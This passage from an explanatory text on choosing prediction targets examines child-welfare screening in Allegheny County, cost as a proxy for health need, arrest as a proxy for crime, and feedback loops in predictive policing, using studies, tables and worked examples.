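Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. These workers wanted to know whether a child was in danger now. One supervisor said truant teenagers could get high scores because of their past contact with public services, although missing school did not put a 15-year-old at high risk. A screener made the more basic objection that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the probability that the tool estimates. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) defines the target for call screening as the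 risk if nobody intervenes. The same screener had understood that the tool would find families who slip through the cracks, but thought it kept flagging those who were "tripping on every single crack that they seem to encounter".

The designers chose the two-year period to complement the workers' attention to the present. The choice is defensible, and some workers accepted it in principle but did not know how to weigh a two-year forecast against an allegation about today. Others thought long-term risk was not part of their job. The county had also told the workers little about how the model worked, because it feared they would manipulate its inputs. The workers improvised by guessing scores together and by rerunning the tool with a family member left out.

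It is harder to say how much the score affects decisions. Some workers said they never changed a recommendation because of it, yet Kawakami and colleagues watched it lead one of them to investigate a report instead of dismissing it. Several felt pressure not to override the tool too often. But when a technical fault showed screeners wrong scores in the first year, their decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones. Thirteen people in one office are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found something similar in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

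AP (2023) reported that critics of the tool had filed several civil rights complaints about it the previous autumn, and that Justice Department lawyers had encouraged them. At the end of October 2026, the county's web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it as in use. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the construct, but the target described in the department's 2024 review is removal by a court. A new screener who had read only the web page would not know that the score predicts removal.

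### Deciding whether to build at all

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) is designed to help public agencies decide whether to go ahead with a proposed AI system, and on what conditions. It is meant for use before a specification sheet, when the agency has only a proposal. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues developed the guidebook with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four public agencies and three advocacy groups in the United States. It consists of questions for people in these roles to discuss together, covering the system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and of modelling, and how the agency would govern it.

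At the hospital, such a discussion might conclude that doctors could simply nominate patients, or that paying for another 200 places would do more good than a better way of rationing the first 200. Parents, lawyers and social workers made a similar argument about child welfare in discussion groups summarised in Allegheny County's review, saying that the money spent on predictive tools would be better given to families. Managers who had already commissioned a model would find such a conclusion hard to accept, and the guidebook cannot make an agency act on it. The 2024 paper describes how the team designed the guidebook, but does not test whether agencies that use it make better choices.

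### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, goes further and argues that some decisions about people should not be based on machine-learning predictions of their futures, a practice it calls *predictive optimisation*. Developers justify the practice by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but the paper argues that it fails by those standards.

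The paper objects that the target may not match the construct, that the training data may come from a different population or period, and that an accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision because the decision changes what happens. It also objects that people may find it hard to contest their scores, may learn to game them, and may belong to a group for which the model works badly in ways that technical adjustments cannot repair. Finally, the paper questions whether anyone can predict social outcomes well. In Allegheny County, a 2019 internal report cited in *Better Together?* (2025) put the tool's c statistic at 0.72, so when a removed child was compared with one who stayed at home, the tool ranked the removed child lower in more than a quarter of pairs.

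The paper claims that all of these points apply to each of the eight applications it examines, including the Allegheny tool, and that redesigning a system does not easily remove them, although a developer could answer any single point by improving the system. It concludes that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, instead of critics having to show that it is.

The best reply is that Allegheny's staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day and would still be predicting without the tool, only informally. The county reports that before 2016 staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison is partly circular, since it uses the tool's own measure of risk. The evidence on race is better. Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a study accepted for publication in May 2026, found that the tool reduced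 the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions and in removals. In an earlier version of the study, cited in the county's review, the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits the workers instead. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Rittenhouse compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, whereas the GroupLens researchers compared staff who had the tool with what the tool would have done alone. On this evidence, staff using the tool were fairer than either staff or the tool would have been alone, at least by these measures.

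Most of this evidence is about screening and removal, which the agency controls. An outcome the agency does not control would provide a stronger test. *Better Together?* describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, that measured one such outcome, hospital admissions for injury. According to the Allegheny review, access to the tool narrowed the gap in these admissions between Black and white children by 56%.

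The reply therefore works reasonably well for call screening, where an agency cannot investigate everyone and researchers have compared the tool with what staff did before. It does not justify a tool whose developers have made no such comparison, or one that rations help an agency could afford to offer to everybody. It also does not answer the screeners' complaint about the target, because a model can be fairer than unaided staff and still predict a different outcome from the one they are trying to judge. Zhang and Coston, who work on making such models valid, add that validity does not settle whether to deploy one in a field like child welfare, where surveillance and the agency's power over families also matter.

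## Testing a label against its purpose: health-care cost as a measure of need

Once a team has written down the outcome that matters, it can test a label against that outcome. In the best-known test of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was much like the hypothetical hospital's.

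The programme offered dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctor to consider whether they would benefit. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. The study does not name the manufacturer, but the Federation of American Scientists calls the episode "the Optum algorithm controversy".

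Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in detail, but the researchers had this one's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later health and costs. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White, from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance could not explain the results.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

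If a score measures need, two groups of patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year after the algorithm scored them. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the team associates with a 30% difference in death rates.

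The algorithm's label was total medical spending in the following year, and it predicted spending almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. So for patients with the same score R:

average cost: Black ≈ White

average number of conditions: Black > White

Both lines can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a simplified example, suppose a health system spends $5,000 per condition on one group of patients and $4,000 on another. A cost model would then correctly forecast $20,000 for both a patient with four conditions in the first group and a patient with five in the second.

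Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, even when insured. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if care often came late.

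### What the 46.5% figure describes

The study's most quoted result is that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Many readers take this as the effect of training the algorithm on a better label. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the increase.

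The figure comes from a simulation that involved no new model. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients above the 97th percentile. They took a White patient just above the line and a Black patient just below it, and if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, by which time 46.5% of those above the line were Black.

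A hospital could not select patients this way, because the swaps rely on conditions recorded during the year that the algorithm was supposed to predict, and they never give a place to a White patient below the cut-off, however ill. The simulation is better understood as a measure of the size of the gap at the cut-off. Its result may also depend on details of the analysis, since *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, an undated set of slides by Mullainathan, describes the same kind of swap but gives 36.1%.

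### Three labels compared

To compare labels, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method for each, left out race, and tested each model on patients it had not seen. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

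| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. This is the realistic counterpart to the 46.5%. The hospital would lose some ability to find expensive patients but hardly any ability to find those with avoidable costs. A data scientist who looked only at the first three columns might think the choice of label was minor.

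The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with the same scores. If the doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers mostly follow a score that predicts the wrong outcome.

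After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data, features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment was a step in developing a better product, so it does not show that patients received better care.

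### When cost is the right target

An insurer that needs to know next year's bill should predict cost, because cost is then the quantity of interest and not a proxy for it. Medicare Advantage, in which private plans cover more than half of the people in the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, also needs cost predictions. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that the government adjusts payments to plans for each member's expected cost, so that plans have less reason to attract cheap members and avoid expensive ones. A model that predicted illness but ignored prices would not serve this purpose. But predictions based on past spending can carry past underspending into future budgets, in which case a plan that wanted to give a neglected group more care than before would have to find the extra money elsewhere.

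The manufacturer could also defend cost as a way to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest costs might benefit most. Predicting cost was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

But the evidence on such programmes weakens this defence. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home, and they do not reduce costs overall. Total cost is therefore a poor label for choosing patients for these programmes, though it is a good one for forecasting spending. Even a manager who cared only about money would do better to look for avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the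 total-cost model did, and 21.0% of the patients it selected were Black, compared with 14.1% for the total-cost model.

### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a condition enters the record only after a patient sees a doctor and is diagnosed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer gave an early example in their 2017 paper, with a model that predicted strokes from hospital records. Its strongest predictors included earlier strokes and heart disease, but also accidental injuries, sinusitis and screening for colon cancer. Sinusitis is unlikely to cause strokes. The model was probably predicting, in part, who uses health care, because people who seek care for sinusitis also tend to seek care for stroke symptoms and so get diagnosed.

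Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much the records miss. They used UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with results in the range for diabetes had no record of a diagnosis or treatment. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no action. But when choosing which people without a diagnosis to test, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests.

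Checking a model against diagnoses recorded later would not have been a safe test. Among the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood was already in the anaemia range.

If Black patients in the American study were less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded difference of 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions. This is plausible, given the barriers to care that lowered their costs. But the bias can also run the other way. In UK Biobank, anaemia was more likely to be recorded for non-white participants and those in the most deprived areas, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. A team should therefore treat diagnoses as a better measure of need than cost, but still an imperfect one.

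### Running the test on another label

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned the approach into a procedure for organisations that build or buy health algorithms. They recommend starting with a list of every algorithm in use and a senior person responsible for it. For each algorithm, the team writes down the *actual target*, the variable it predicts, and the *ideal target*, what it should predict given the decision it informs. In the terms used here, these are the target variable and the construct.

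Finding out what a model actually predicts can take some work. In the playbook's example, the head of the team using a "risk engine" says only that it predicts risk, and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost. A table that the playbook credits to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 paper lists other mismatches. Clinics want to know which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but their models predict any missed appointment, including those missed for lack of transport. A model of "disease onset" may predict when a provider bills an insurer under the disease's code.

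The team then needs a closer measure of the ideal target for at least some cases. Experts contribute most at this step. Researchers at one medical centre checked the Emergency Severity Index, which American emergency departments use to decide who should be seen first. The index partly depends on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use. The researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then worked with physicians and data scientists to translate the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records. The index identified these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

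Suppose the hypothetical hospital's managers have a cost model, and the nurses worry about patients who live far away. The data scientist groups patients into bands by predicted cost. She randomly picks 100 patients who live nearby and 100 who live far away from each band. Nurses who have not seen the predictions then assess whether each patient has a high level of need.

| Rank by predicted cost | Average cost, near | Average cost, far | High need, near | High need, far |
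|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | $31,000 | $30,000 | 60% | 78% |
| Next 3,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | 35% | 57% |
| Other 36,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 6% | 10% |

The problem shows up in the need columns, and anyone who checked only cost, the model's actual target, would miss it. In the top band, distant patients are 18 percentage points more likely than nearby patients to be in high need, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 31 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Distant patients in the second band are about as needy as nearby patients in the top one, so distant patients have to be sicker to get the same score. The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, but that row contains so many people that the hospital should take a larger sample before dismissing it.

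Comparing groups may not reveal a label that is equally bad for all of them, so the team should also read down the need columns to check whether need rises with the score.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. Places in the extra-care programme are scarce, so giving one to the wrong patient takes it from someone else, and the right comparison is average need at equal scores. In emergency triage, a missed heart attack may be fatal, while a quick examination takes few resources, so the playbook recommends paying particular attention to how many critical cases the algorithm misses in each group.

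Obermeyer and colleagues concede that their closer measures of need are also imperfect, since even blood pressure is known only for patients who come in for care. They advise checking the score against several measures. In *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), Guerdan, Wu and colleagues count measurement error as one of five sources of bias in target variables. They also note that a decision can affect the outcome, as when enrolling a patient in a programme changes their later health and costs.

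If the label fails, the team retrains the model on a label closer to need, leaves everything else unchanged and repeats the comparison. It should keep at least one measure of need out of the training, because a model tends to score well on whatever it learned to predict. The manufacturer's 84% reduction in bias is open to this objection because the new index included predicted health, and the researchers measured the remaining bias by counting chronic conditions.

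Sometimes the records contain no better label. One playbook partner wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had an HbA1c test, and treating them as healthy would have hidden those with the least access to care. So the partner trained a model only on patients with a test result, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested patients with high scores. The kits matter because untested people may differ from tested ones in ways the model cannot detect. If neither a new label nor new data solves the problem, the playbook recommends suspending or abandoning the algorithm.

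### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Some health systems have replaced cost with another label, but they have not necessarily tested the new one. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) describe an audit of a model that helps care managers at UC Davis Health in California find patients who might benefit from their services. The model predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next twelve months. A team that included specialists in health equity met for two years, sought the views of patients, and checked the model on 114,311 people. The team found that the model underestimated the risk of hospitalisation for Black, Hispanic and several other groups relative to White patients, and for people in disadvantaged areas.

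This finding was useful, but it concerned only the outcome the model was built to predict. The health system had chosen that outcome in advance because it needed to reduce unplanned hospital use, and the audit compared predictions with it rather than with a separate measure of need. Hospital use misses people who stay at home with a serious illness. It can also overstate need, for example when someone without a regular doctor goes to an emergency department for a minor complaint.

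Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that this is a general weakness of audits, most of which examine error rates and controls after an institution has already chosen the objective. They want every audit to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, which proxies the system uses and why they represent the goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu misread the 46.5% figure, but this does not affect their proposal. Under it, someone would have had to defend in writing the use of cost as a measure of need.

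Other researchers have tried to automate part of the test. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes AEquity, a metric based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients whom a total-cost model put at high risk, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, although differences remained among patients at lower risk. The metric could help a team notice a suspicious label early, but it can compare only the labels people give it. A label unrelated to health, such as the last digit of a patient's phone number, might also show no difference between the groups.

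## Arrest records as a measure of crime

A team that predicts crime can rarely check its labels the way a hospital can, by having nurses assess a sample of patients, because people who have got away with an offence have good reason not to admit it. Courts nonetheless use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to release before trial, how to sentence and whom to parole. Judges want to know whether someone will commit another crime (Y*), but the tools usually predict whether police will arrest that person again (Y). Guerdan and colleagues note that this outcome exists only for people whom a court has released. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the bias of COMPAS, a well-known American tool of this kind, to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

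### From an offence to a conviction

Most offences enter the records because somebody reports them. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) covers an annual US government survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not the police heard of them. Police received reports of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. The share was 75% for vehicle theft but 40% for simple assault, the least serious kind of violence in the survey. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, don't want to get the offender into trouble, or doubt that the police would help.

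Drug possession has no victim to report it, so it comes to light mainly where officers patrol, stop cars and search people. Software now also influences whom officers stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans licence-plate reader data and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. If the resulting arrests are later used as labels to train a new model, those labels will partly reflect which vehicles the older model flagged.

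Arrest records leave out the crimes that police know about but don't solve, and they include some innocent people. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, by an arrest or by "exceptional means", such as the death of the suspect. Multiplying these figures by the reporting rates suggests that roughly a quarter of serious violent crimes and one in twenty property crimes lead to an arrest. These estimates are rough because the two sources cover different years and define crimes somewhat differently.

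Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. They may drop a case because the police arrested the wrong person, but also because a witness refuses to testify. A conviction label therefore includes fewer innocent people than an arrest label and misses more guilty ones. It also misses every crime that never reached the police. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary between places and over time, for instance with police resources.

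### Two neighbourhoods with the same risk

Suppose that Northside and Southside are neighbourhoods that each have 1,000 people with a criminal record, and that 200 of them in each neighbourhood reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in Northside, a quarter of those in Southside, and no one else. The records then show 100 rearrests in Northside and 50 in Southside.

A model that uses neighbourhood as a feature predicts a 10% risk for everyone in Northside and 5% for everyone in Southside. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for arrest, but the true risk of reoffending is 20% in both neighbourhoods. A model without that feature predicts 7.5% for everyone.

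Adding neighbourhood to the model lowers its average squared error in predicting arrest from 0.0694 to 0.0688, so a data scientist who tests the model on arrest records has a reason to keep neighbourhood in. It also raises the error in predicting reoffending from 0.1756 to 0.1763. These changes are small, but the model now ranks every Northside resident above every Southside resident, although residents of the two neighbourhoods are equally likely to reoffend.

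The damage is easier to see when the model also has a useful feature, such as age. Suppose half the people in each neighbourhood are under 30, and that younger people reoffend more often:

| Group of 500 people | Reoffend | Rearrested | Predicted risk, age only | Predicted risk, age and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, under 30 | 120 | 60 | 9% | 12% |
| Northside, 30 or over | 80 | 40 | 6% | 8% |
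| Southside, under 30 | 120 | 30 | 9% | 6% |
| Southside, 30 or over | 80 | 20 | 6% | 4% |

The county can supervise 1,000 people. If it uses the age-only model, it chooses everyone under 30, of whom 240 reoffend and 90 are rearrested. If it uses the fuller model, it chooses everyone in Northside, of whom 200 reoffend and 100 are rearrested. The fuller model finds 40 fewer people who will reoffend, but it looks better on arrest records because it finds ten more who will be rearrested.

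The team can't learn from arrest records what share of reoffenders the police catch. If it knew that police catch half of reoffenders in Northside and a quarter in Southside, it could divide the predicted risks of arrest by those rates to get the risks of reoffending.

### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Data scientists often give a model every feature they have, on the theory that useful information will help and useless information will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the one that the team might add. Let f(X, Z) be the best possible prediction of the proxy Y from both, and f(X) the best possible prediction from X alone. If

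Cov( f(X, Z), Y* | X ) ≤ 0

then leaving Z out gives an average squared error on the true outcome Y* that is at least as low, and strictly lower if Z changes the predictions at all. The condition means that, among people who are alike on X, those whom the fuller model rates as riskier are no more likely to offend. The two neighbourhoods are the borderline case, in which the covariance is zero.

A simpler condition applies if the prediction is linear in Z. The team should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z's correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

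Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in a heavily policed area can correlate negatively with future offending and positively with future arrest. If two people each have three past arrests, the one in the more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to build up that record, and so is less likely to offend again. But the heavy policing makes a new arrest more likely. This argument depends on neighbourhood having little effect on offending itself. If the effect is strong enough, including neighbourhood improves predictions of offending as well as of arrest.

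These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a feature that fails them may still do harm. The usual advice is right when the proxy equals the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the features, because extra features then do not make the best prediction worse. Arrest data do not fit this case if arrest rates differ between neighbourhoods.

A data scientist can calculate the correlation between neighbourhood and arrest, but not between neighbourhood and offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this unknown correlation can affect whether a model should include location. They used data on 25,918 people whom police in a large US county had arrested for felonies, with real rearrests but simulated offending. The model without location ranked people's risk of reoffending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend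 than others of the same age and record, while the model with location did better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

They also tried the idea on a synthetic copy of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' health-care study, which includes a measure of need. Whatever the size of the programme, a model that predicted cost from 128 features of patients' current health found more high-need patients than one that also used their past costs and demographic details.

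### Arrests for violent crime

In reply, supporters of risk assessment reasonably propose predicting only arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug or traffic offences. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this argument using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

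| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

Police were more than twice as likely to make an arrest after a murder as after a rape. A tool trained on rearrests would therefore tend to underestimate the risk from people likely to commit sexual offences, and might lead judges to treat them too leniently.

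Geography accounts for much of the racial gap, which is the reverse of the one researchers usually find for drug offences. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, so the rates in the two-neighbourhood example are realistic. Police in each city arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But 89% of offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in Nashville, and Memphis accounted for half of all incidents in Tennessee with a Black offender. A model trained on rearrests across the state would tend to underestimate the risk of violence in Memphis. This would not benefit Black residents, who are the victims in most assaults by Black offenders.

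Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is that police may put less effort into solving the less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The other is that agencies may record crimes differently. Some, for example, may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. When the team adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between race and arrest changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents they included, so no single correction for race would fix the label.

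The defence is strongest for murder, where arrest rates are high and the racial gap is fairly small. It is weaker for violence as a whole, since most violent incidents are assaults. Choosing a better target also doesn't change the features. Most tools use a person's earlier arrests as a predictor, and those arrests came from the same uneven process.

### Feedback in predictive policing

Some police departments use models to predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. If the crimes those patrols discover are then used to train the model, its predictions affect its future labels.

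Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records of drug crime were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, with about 200 times as many arrests as elsewhere. They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing software, on the police records. It would have targeted Black people for extra policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

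No officer in Oakland acted on these predictions. The city's police turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated patrols that found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then gave an increasingly high probability that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen. Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers reply that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the feedback result does not depend on their map of drug use.

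*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the effect mathematically as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day an officer draws a ball, patrols the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

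Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other. If patrols were proportional to crime, she would spend 47.6% of her time in the neighbourhood with less crime, but in the model she eventually stops going there. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the model starts with, so one neighbourhood can end up with far more patrols even though it has no more crime.

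Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the data no matter where the officer goes. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the quieter neighbourhood gets 37.6% of patrols if residents' reports have a tenth of the weight in the data, and 46.4% if they have half. The second figure is close to the right answer, but it depends on residents of both neighbourhoods reporting crime equally readily.

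The team also proposes that if officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those in the other area. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The remedy may not work if the crimes that officers find don't reflect the true rates.

More recent simulations suggest that runaway feedback is common but not inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not when changes in the pattern of recorded crime moved police attention to other neighbourhoods.

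The best evidence for the defence comes from an experiment with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the areas, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, crimes that police mostly learn about from the public. The ethnic make-up of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but more crime happened there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

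Two of the three researchers founded PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. It shows that the software was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. The experiment was also a poor test for feedback that builds up slowly, because it lasted less than nine months in each division and software days alternated with analyst days in the same places.

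### Who knows what about the label

Surveys and court records can help a team judge an arrest label, but they have faults too. In the American victim survey, the share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. People's behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The 2024 figures come from half the usual sample, because the government was testing a new questionnaire on the other half. Victim surveys also can't supply labels for individual defendants, because they collect victims' accounts of crimes and don't follow offenders.

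*Man and machine* describes outcomes such as failure to appear in court as more reliable, because they depend less on police resources. Failure to appear is a sensible target if a judge wants to know who will miss a hearing, but it is a poor measure of danger to the public, because someone may miss a hearing for lack of transport.

Some rules now deal with these problems. The European Union's AI Act classes predicting reoffending as high-risk and requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool in Catalan prisons. Wooten reported on 30 November in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that New York legislators were still weighing how much oversight police AI needs.

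To comply with such a duty, a developer must find out how the labels came about, and no single group knows all of it. Police officers know where patrols go, when a crackdown began and which offences they look for without waiting for a call. PredPol relied on this kind of knowledge when it decided not to predict drug crime. It told Mic that officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Defence lawyers know why cases collapse and why some clients plead guilty to charges they might have beaten, but they rarely meet offenders whom police never caught.

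Criminologists have tried to learn about some of the offences missing from arrest records by interviewing prisoners and following young people over many years. Most offenders in such studies commit a few crimes a year, but a small group commit more than 100 and run a low risk of arrest for each one. A count of arrests is therefore a poor guide to how often a person offends. These studies cover particular groups and places, so someone still has to judge whether the findings apply elsewhere.

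Residents know whether their neighbours call the police, and what happens when they do. In the example, people in Southside might say they stopped reporting assaults after officers failed to turn up, and a police commander might say that Northside has twice as many patrols. Either fact would give the data scientist a reason to doubt that Northside's higher arrest rate meant more crime.

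## Outcomes that earlier decisions have changed

Health-care cost and arrest make poor labels because neither is what people ultimately care about. Doctors care about death directly, and hospitals record it reliably. But pneumonia models trained on accurate records of deaths in the 1990s still underestimated the risk from asthma, because doctors had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. This effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes is called *decision dependency*.

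### Repairing the pneumonia model

The neural network was the project's most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody could inspect the network to find out. So the team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but a person could change the asthma weight by hand.

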